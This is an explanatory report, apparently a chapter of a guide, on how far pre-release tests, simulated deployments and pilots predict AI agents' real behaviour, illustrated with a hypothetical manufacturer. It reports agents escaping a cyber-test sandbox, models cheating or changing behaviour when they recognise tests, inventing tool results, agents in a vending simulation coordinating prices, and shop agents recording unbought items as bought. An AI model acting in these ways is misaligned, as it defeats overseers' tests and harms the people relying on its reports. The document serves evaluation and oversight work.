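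METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. Some activity was missing from their data. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information, though METR was willing to say where it disagreed about important omissions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about the text.

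Like OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lost control of a test. In August it reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet controls, started monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designed its tests. By October it could resume most of its evaluations.

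AISI's experience illustrates a conflict between external validity and containment. Giving agents internet access makes a test more realistic, but it also makes an escape more harmful. Testers can partly avoid this conflict by giving agents saved copies of websites and simulated people to contact, but then they need to validate the simulation again.

### Guidance on containment

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security and intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026. The guidance mainly concerns tests of AI systems' hacking abilities, especially when agents can run code, use credentials or reach networks, or when testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It advises organisations not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to contain an agent. DeepMind's mathematics agents illustrate why, since they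 cheated despite clear instructions.

ASD recommends that organisations start with threat modelling, which means working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It then advises them to limit permissions, use short-lived credentials that they can revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. They should also use lessons from incidents to improve later tests.

Much of this also applies to the manufacturer, even though it isn't testing hacking skills. Its agents would most likely escape the sandbox because somebody copied the purchasing software and forgot to remove the live connection to a supplier. The buying agent would then place a real order for 105,000 units during what everybody thinks is a test. Credentials that work only inside the sandbox would prevent this even if the agent ignored its instructions. The company should also rehearse a shutdown while orders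 are waiting in a queue, because the software may still send those orders after the agents stop.

In the US, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives similar advice to organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. One is to validate and secure the monitors. The manufacturer could validate its monitors by planting a forbidden but harmless action, such as a message to a dummy address outside the sandbox, and timing how long it takes someone to notice. Another practice is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents after an incident.

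An agent contained in a sandbox may still be unsafe to release. In July, ASD (2026) advised organisations to deploy agents progressively and to increase their autonomy only as confidence and assurance improve. After a clean sandbox test, the manufacturer's buying agent might next be allowed to draft real orders that only a person can send.

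## Whether tests before release predict behaviour after it

Before the manufacturer lets its buying agent draft real orders, it has to decide how far to trust a sandbox test that found no problems. The most direct evidence would be a record comparing what such tests predicted for earlier systems with what those systems did. Such a record is evidence of criterion validity, which is how well a score predicts an accepted outcome.

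Models may behave differently after release than they did in tests before it. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that reliable safety testing before release had become harder. Models more often distinguished test settings from real use and more often exploited loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Several later studies measured parts of this gap.

### Forecasting a release from old conversations

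OpenAI has tried to forecast how often its new ChatGPT models would misbehave (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers start with a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, the forecast is the rate at which a grading model finds it in the replies. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

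Unlike a benchmark, a random sample of real conversations contains each kind of request about as often as users make it, and nobody has to think of the prompts.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and the team left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly cover the model's own conduct, such as inventing a tool's result.

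Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other is the naive forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For harmful content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). The simulation was right in all five cases where the methods differed, but three of those concern extremist content, for which Challenging Prompts registered no failures with any model and so predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. When the team added the other categories, the simulation predicted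 the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for rare and common events. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome when some kinds of misbehaviour are about 100 times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the naive forecast.

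The team's main hypothesis, registered in advance, was that the simulation would beat the naive forecast, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates were more stable. The simulation therefore seems most useful for categories in which a new model behaves differently, though a developer can't know beforehand which those will be.

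These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

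The simulation correctly predicted that false reports about tools would triple, which the naive forecast missed completely. The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become less common, but the actual rate was 21 times its forecast. The naive forecast didn't predict an improvement and was wrong by a factor of about three.

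The team froze a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and froze a second set, the one in the table, on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the naive forecast (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006), but the team then found errors in the data it had registered, and correcting them raised the p-value to 0.047. Because the team made those corrections after seeing the outcomes, it doesn't treat the result as confirmed.

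The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a short track record. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before release. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in real conversations with GPT-5.4. From this they infer that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit always detects any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

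The comparison also depends on the graders' accuracy. OpenAI used the same graders before and after release, which makes the two rates comparable but hides any error the graders make both times. If a grader misses half of all invented facts, the forecast can exactly match the rate measured after release while both are half the true rate.

Even a realistic simulation of deployment will probably miss very rare harms. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore lists deployment simulation as one method among several, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

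### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. The model and the kind of conversation are then the same, so any difference between these test replies and GPT-5.4's real ones must come from the environment. The effect of the conversations is the difference between these test replies and the ones GPT-5.4 gave when continuing conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment.

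Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-5.4 misbehaves 40 times per 100,000 replies in real use. In the test environment, it misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 replies when it continues conversations from its own users, and 15 times when it continues conversations from GPT-5.2's users. The test environment lowers the rate by a factor of 4, and using the older conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 15 is too low by a factor of about 2.7.

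Differences between the test environment and the real one caused most of the largest errors in the real data. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was software that generated the test replies differently from the live product. They have since fixed it, but only another forecast can show whether it was the cause.

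Changes in the conversations also mattered, though less. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of the weekly variation came from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new system prompts. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been a better guide.

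Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Old and unrepresentative data still seems to be of some use, at least for chatbots.

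### Agents that use tools

Simulating an agent is harder because its next step may depend on files, servers and other things outside the conversation. Recreating all of these is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on the live versions could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues worked on this problem with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model simulated the tools' responses. To make these realistic, it could consult the original record, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Another model then saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when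 the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The simulation also reproduced GPT-5.4's known rates of misbehaviour on these tasks fairly well. This is encouraging, but it is better evidence that the simulation is realistic than that it can predict behaviour. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have overlooked the kinds of mistake it tends to make when simulating. The team also forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent, but it doesn't compare that forecast with what GPT-5.5 later did.

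### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results can be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to measure this awareness. Researchers can ask a model whether an interaction is a test, have an LLM judge check its written reasoning for statements that it is, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity.

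Williams and colleagues used versions of the first two with GPT-5.2. They also counted "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the developer oversees or grades the model.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
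| The model's reasoning contains metagaming | 0.8–76% | 0.12% |

The tests were easy to spot because many had the format of an exam question or told the model to write its answer to a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the model mistook for tests were mostly from people doing homework or trying out what ChatGPT could do. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations, which is one of the best arguments for the method.

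None of these measures directly counts how often a model recognises a test while working on it. The first shows that a transcript contains enough clues to identify a test, but the question may prompt the model to look for them. The second misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

The second problem can reverse an apparent trend. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests as tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of this.

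The same uncertainty applies to more recent figures. According to the trade publication Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention them less often. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

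Researchers have therefore turned to models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of six models clearly differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, although more than 93.9% of their responses mentioned no awareness of being tested. This may mean that the models recognised the tests, but the two sets of prompts may also differ in subject and format, and activity can reflect those differences without the model recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal activity alone suggested awareness in 6.5% of turns and that the model stated its awareness in about 1%. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear.

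Such readings are hard to verify because nobody has an independent record of what the model recognised. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. On one set of exam-style questions, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers, while the reasoning mentioned a test question in only 17%. They then tested three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict, before the sign appeared, which answers would contain it.

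The sign is also an imperfect label. In a set of agent scenarios called Agentic Misalignment, it appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation. The model had presumably read the prompt, so researchers can infer very little from the sign's absence on agent tasks.

### What awareness does to test results

The usual worry is that models behave better when they know they are being watched. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. In November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from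 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the results tentative, but the difference between two successive versions suggests that a test that worked on one model may not work on the next.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied what OpenAI agents decided to do when they came across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was about.

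Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its true purpose substantially improved their results, and giving a false purpose made the results substantially worse. This could also explain peralice's result, because the extra line mentioned behaviour and so hinted at what the test was measuring. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

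Awareness of being tested sometimes has little effect on a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluations significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open models in which adding or removing statements of awareness changed the answers little, if at all.

Because the direction of the difference is uncertain, the manufacturer can't easily tell how to adjust a simulated failure rate. If agents sometimes do worse in tests, applying Reid and colleagues' safety factor could make an already pessimistic estimate even more pessimistic. For a model like Fable 5.2, the same factor might be too small. The company could run its scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test, and with different stated purposes. If the results change a lot, it shouldn't rely on those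 from any single version.

Outsiders may soon know more about how well OpenAI's own tests work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a plan for the research organisation's staff to spend six weeks at the company, examining how well its alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

### Benchmark scores and office work

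The same question applies to tests of ability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong compared these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, marked by hand to the standard the group expects of its employees. None of the six models met that standard, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%, a 17-point difference that did not appear in the index.

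An earlier round suggests that such results can change quickly. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, shared the lead at 65%. If the tasks and marking stayed the same, one model improved by 17 points within about a month while the other didn't improve. The index was a decent guide to the two models' relative performance in October but a poor one in November.

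Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance in real work. Designers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over earlier models instead of comparing models with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks. A single index can also hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable leads 167 to 164 on software engineering.

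The office tasks are still only a small test. The October round had 11, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round was about the same size and the gap between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the standard error of the average gap would be about 7.5 points. The 17-point gap would then probably reflect a real difference, but it might be half or one and a half times as large with other tasks. Both models were still current in early December 2026, and a manufacturer choosing between them would learn more from testing both on a dozen of its own past orders than from Epoch's index or its office tasks.

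### A laboratory trial with novices

The stakes are much higher in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

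The companies may still have been right to add safeguards. They had concluded only that they couldn't rule out a danger, which is compatible with the danger being small. The lack of a statistically significant difference also doesn't prove that the models were no help. Suppose 5% of people can complete a difficult task without AI and 10% can with it. A trial with about 76 people in each group would usually miss that difference.

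The trial does show why a high score on written questions is weak evidence about what a novice can do with a model. The novice has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and carry out the steps by hand, and a written test of the model involves none of this. The manufacturer has a similar problem if it tests its forecasting agent alone but relies on planners to spot bad forecasts.

The result is also dated, because developers have released several generations of more capable models since mid-2025 and people have had more practice using them. The trial is a reason to doubt that benchmark scores translate directly into practical help, but it can't show that today's models give novices no help. Testing that would require repeating the trial with current models, which would probably also be outdated by the time the results came out.

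### Forecasting a group of agents

Williams and colleagues forecast the next reply of a single model, and Epoch graded the work of one model at a time. Neither study is evidence that anyone can forecast what a group of interacting agents will do.

Deployment simulation is easiest to apply to single steps. If the manufacturer already uses agents and wants to change their model, it can cut off the record of each past job just before the forecasting agent reads a chart, and let the new model continue from there. This gives a reasonable estimate of how often the new agent will misread charts. It doesn't show how the other agents will respond to a misreading, because the records contain only their replies to the old agent.

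To study a cascade, the company has to let all four agents run from the starting point and simulate everything they touch. The differences in input that caused only moderate errors for ChatGPT could then grow with every exchange. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they were simulating conversations between one model and one person. Four agents that read one another's work have many more opportunities to diverge from the record.

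The method of separating errors may be more useful to the company than the forecasts. Before testing the new model, the company can run its existing agents through the simulation and compare their behaviour there with their behaviour in real use. If the agents place duplicate orders in 4% of real jobs but 0.5% of simulated ones, the simulated environment is inaccurate, and the company can fix it without waiting for the new system to fail. A company with no agents yet can only start from the records of its human staff, which, like WildChat, may still be a rough guide.

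Evaluation awareness could also be a bigger problem in groups of agents. In the Hugging Face incident, agents told one another how the scorer worked. If one of the manufacturer's agents notices that a supplier's address is fake and mentions it in a shared file, the others may all treat the rest of the run as a test, so a single unrealistic detail could affect the whole result.

The hardest part is checking the forecast, because the manufacturer handles only 100 sales reports a year, whereas OpenAI sampled about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 in two weeks. If the manufacturer expects one wrong order every five years, as in the earlier estimate, it would learn almost nothing from a year without one. It can check forecasts of more common events, such as how often planners have to correct a draft order. A forecast of 10% implies about ten corrections a year, give or take three. The manufacturer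 could therefore tell within a year that the forecast was wrong if the true rate were 30%, but not if it were 15%.

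## Pilots and monitored deployment

A pilot lets the manufacturer start checking its forecasts against real outcomes without handing over the whole business. It is the third of the four testing stages that Reid and colleagues recommend, and comes before full deployment with monitoring.

### What limits a pilot needs

A pilot should be small enough that the organisation can afford for it to fail, which requires limits on scale, authority, duration and reversibility.

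| Limit | Question | Possible answer for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How much of the work do the agents get? | One product line and two suppliers |
| Authority | What can they do without a person? | Draft orders that only a planner can send |
| Duration | When does the trial end? | After six months, unless managers renew it |
| Reversibility | What can the company undo? | Any order, because both suppliers accept cancellations within two days |

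A pilot that lacks one of these limits can still do a lot of damage. Restricting the agents to one product line would not help much if the buying agent could order 105,000 units of it, and a spending cap would not cover contracts that outlast the trial.

The company could begin by giving the agents no authority. Lukas Petersson runs Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by putting them in charge of small businesses. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he suggests that large companies build a "shadow copy" of themselves, let AI run it alongside the real one and see where it fails. A shadow run is completely reversible, but it can't show how suppliers would respond to the agents' orders, because those orders are never sent.

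The pilot's records should let an investigator work out what happened and why. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a simulated vending business, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Reid and colleagues (2026) recommend logging the agents' actions, messages, memory and plans, as well as changes in their surroundings and measures such as response times. They add that each running copy of an agent needs its own identity in the logs, since two copies of one design can behave differently.

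The manufacturer should also record what its staff do. If a planner corrects a draft order and the software keeps only the corrected version, the error will not appear in the pilot's results. The log should include the original draft, the correction, the reason for it and how long the planner took. It should include the orders that went well too, because ten errors in 50 orders is far worse than ten in 5,000.

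### A shop run by one agent

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on the staff's Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and secretly posed as the wholesaler.

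Claudius quickly found suppliers of unusual products and refused requests for harmful items, but it was bad at business and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. After an employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all its customers, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

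One failure began on March 31, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after identifying the date as April Fool's Day and explaining the episode as a prank, citing a meeting that never happened. Anthropic does not know what caused the confusion or exactly how it ended.

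### Adding more shops and more agents

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. In the most expensive mistake, an agent agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The same agent accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. The agent cancelled orders from this sale only after someone asked whether it was financially viable and the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance.

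In one deployment, two agents ran daily operations and a third acted as chief executive. Over several months, Andon Labs never saw an operations agent try to overrule or get around the chief executive. But the agents' messages to one another were consistently wordier and less professional than their messages to customers, and their language became more extreme over time. In the worst cases, the agents treated ordinary problems as so urgent that they stopped using their tools efficiently.

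A later account, also called *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase at Anthropic with newer models, better tools and shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius now worked under a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash and alongside an agent called Clothius, which designed custom merchandise. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. After Seymour Cash was added, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

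Anthropic suspects that the business started making money in spite of supervision by its chief executive, the agent Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved roughly 89% of them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which reduced the shop's revenue. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, a weakness that Reid and colleagues call monoculture. For example, both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

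Anthropic gives more credit to a simple procedure that made Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request. It also thinks Clothius did well because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Both explanations are plausible, but the pilot can't confirm them. Anthropic changed the models, prompts, tools and team during the same period, and customers were getting tired of asking for discounts. To measure the chief executive's effect, Anthropic would have had to run similar shops with and without a chief executive at the same time.

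### How the simulation compared with the shop

Andon Labs had simulated a business like this before it opened a real one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a virtual vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent ordered stock by email, and a language model wrote the suppliers' replies. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages and was scored on the value of its cash and unsold stock at the end.

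Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In its shortest run, it wrongly treated deliveries as having arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee kept coming out of its account. Every model had at least one run that broke down, and these breakdowns did not clearly coincide with when the model's working memory filled up.

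The simulation therefore showed in advance that an agent could run a shop sensibly for weeks and then start getting facts wrong. It didn't reveal the problem with discounts, because a formula calculated daily sales from the price, the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products, and the simulated customers couldn't ask for anything. In the office, customers who asked for discounts were one of the main reasons the shop lost money.

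The average score would also have been a poor forecast of the shop's profits, although the comparison is imperfect because the shop used a newer model. The office shop was also a single continuous run, and even a model that usually does well can have a bad run.

Andon Labs used what it learned to improve the simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. In February 2026, according to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average of just over $8,000, about 13% of that estimate. The manufacturer could do the same with its pilot by adding each surprise to its simulation and checking whether the simulated agents then fail as the real ones did.

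A new difference between the two settings emerged later, when agents in a simulation tried to fix prices, whereas those in the offices had been too generous. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed.

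Newer models, the presence of rivals, or a score that depends only on the final bank balance could explain the difference. The agents may also have recognised that they were in a simulation. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson said that a test may show only how an agent behaves when it believes nobody can get hurt, which was one of Andon Labs' reasons for moving into real businesses. But a real business doesn't entirely remove this problem. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Claudius discovered that parts of its setup were not as Anthropic had described them.

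### Larger pilots

By June 2026 Andon Labs had moved on to larger businesses, each with a lead agent that directs other agents that handle purchasing, logistics and customers. Petersson told Lichtenberg that people probably couldn't run the vending machine much better than the agents do now, but that the shop and café were messier. Petersson's company has a commercial interest in this judgment, so the judgment needs independent evidence.

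A short trial with about 25 journalists at Fortune magazine had more mixed results. They asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference and immediately tried to trick it. It refused to buy firearms, even when an editor produced a fake letter on hotel notepaper. But when it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived barely in time. Testing one request at a time would not have revealed these problems, so a pilot should include periods as busy as the busiest days expected after launch.

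Axios's *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices while human attendants serve customers. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease, and soon made scheduling mistakes and placed large unnecessary orders. The budget limits how much Luna can spend, but a three-year lease is a long commitment for an experiment, and employees can't simply go back to their old jobs if it fails. Andon Labs reduced the risk to the two full-time workers by employing them itself and guaranteeing their pay.

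In all these businesses, one operator controlled the agents and most of the customers were people, so we can learn little from them about what would happen if the manufacturer's buying agent negotiated with a supplier's agent. The simulated price-fixing is a reason to test that arrangement separately, with a person approving every deal.

### Why a pilot can mislead

Close supervision makes a pilot safer but also less like the deployment it is meant to predict. Reid and colleagues warn in a footnote to their 2025 report that such supervision may hide coordination problems that emerge once people are less involved.

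Suppose the manufacturer's agents make a serious error in 2% of draft orders. During the pilot, a planner checks ten drafts a day and catches 90% of the errors, so 0.2% of orders go out wrong. After launch, the same planner has 120 drafts a day and catches 40% of the errors, so 1.2% go out wrong. The failure rate is six times as high, although the agents haven't changed. The company can avoid underestimating this risk during the pilot by counting errors before anyone corrects them.

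Even that count may be too low, because supervision also affects what the agents do next. Andon Labs found that its agents made better decisions after staff or well-meaning customers reminded them to make a profit. Once, when its staff didn't respond to refund requests for a while, the chief executive agent wrote pages of notes about a "nuclear payment apocalypse". The manufacturer could look for similar effects by having planners respond more slowly on randomly chosen days, while the software still blocks any order it can't reverse.

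A pilot is also usually too short to reveal rare failures. If the agents place a disastrous order after 0.2% of sales reports, there is a 90% chance that they will place none after the 50 reports the company receives in six months.

Regulators could help with this problem by combining many firms' results. In the UK Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing programme, financial firms work with the regulator while they try out AI in live markets. If 20 firms each ran a pilot of 50 similar cases, the chance of seeing at least one such failure would rise from 10% to 86%. This works only if the firms' systems are comparable and they define and report failures in the same way. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in 2025, instead paired organisations that deploy generative AI with specialist testing companies. That can improve a firm's tests, but it doesn't replace observing the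 system at work.

Pilot participants are often unusual too. Andon Labs' customers mostly worked in technology and tried to trick the agents several times a day, which helped to find weaknesses but made the shops less realistic. At Anthropic such attempts became less frequent over time, so any fall in failures could be partly due to customers losing interest. Anthropic lent the system to journalists at the Wall Street Journal to get new people trying to trick it. A manufacturer's pilot would probably be too easy instead. If the manufacturer chose its most experienced planners and most reliable suppliers, its agents would face fewer difficulties than they would after launch.

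### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Human review prevented harm in Andon Labs' shops. One customer copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to make the final purchase. A reviewer also stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms for a vending business. But both cases were absurd, and the operation was small enough for staff to read almost every customer conversation. Reviewers would find it much harder to notice an order for 12,500 units instead of 10,500.

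Reid and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse as agents produce more work. People tend to trust automated output too readily, and after many approvals they may stop reading carefully. Eventually they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for a long time without visible harm, because a reviewer who approves everything makes mistakes only when the agents do.

Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. For errors taken from past work, the organisation first has people examine the cases with plenty of time, then compares their answers with what reviewers catch at normal speed. Suppose the manufacturer plants 40 wrong orders while planners handle ten requests an hour and another 40 while they handle 60. If they catch 36 of the first group and 22 of the second, the detection rate falls from 90% to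 55%, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. The company would then need more reviewers, fewer requests or automatic limits on large orders.

Such tests can overestimate how well reviewers catch errors, because planted errors are often easier to spot than natural ones, and people who see an error every hour may stay more alert than those who see one a month. The manufacturer should therefore use real past mistakes where it can, plant them rarely, and make sure its software removes them before they reach a supplier.

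Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. Reid and colleagues recommend letting them pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to tools and reverse actions where possible. They also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need.

### Monitoring after launch

After launch, the organisation can monitor each known failure mode with its own measure. The manufacturer might count duplicate orders, bookings for the wrong date and purchases far above last year's level, and compare the counts with those at launch.

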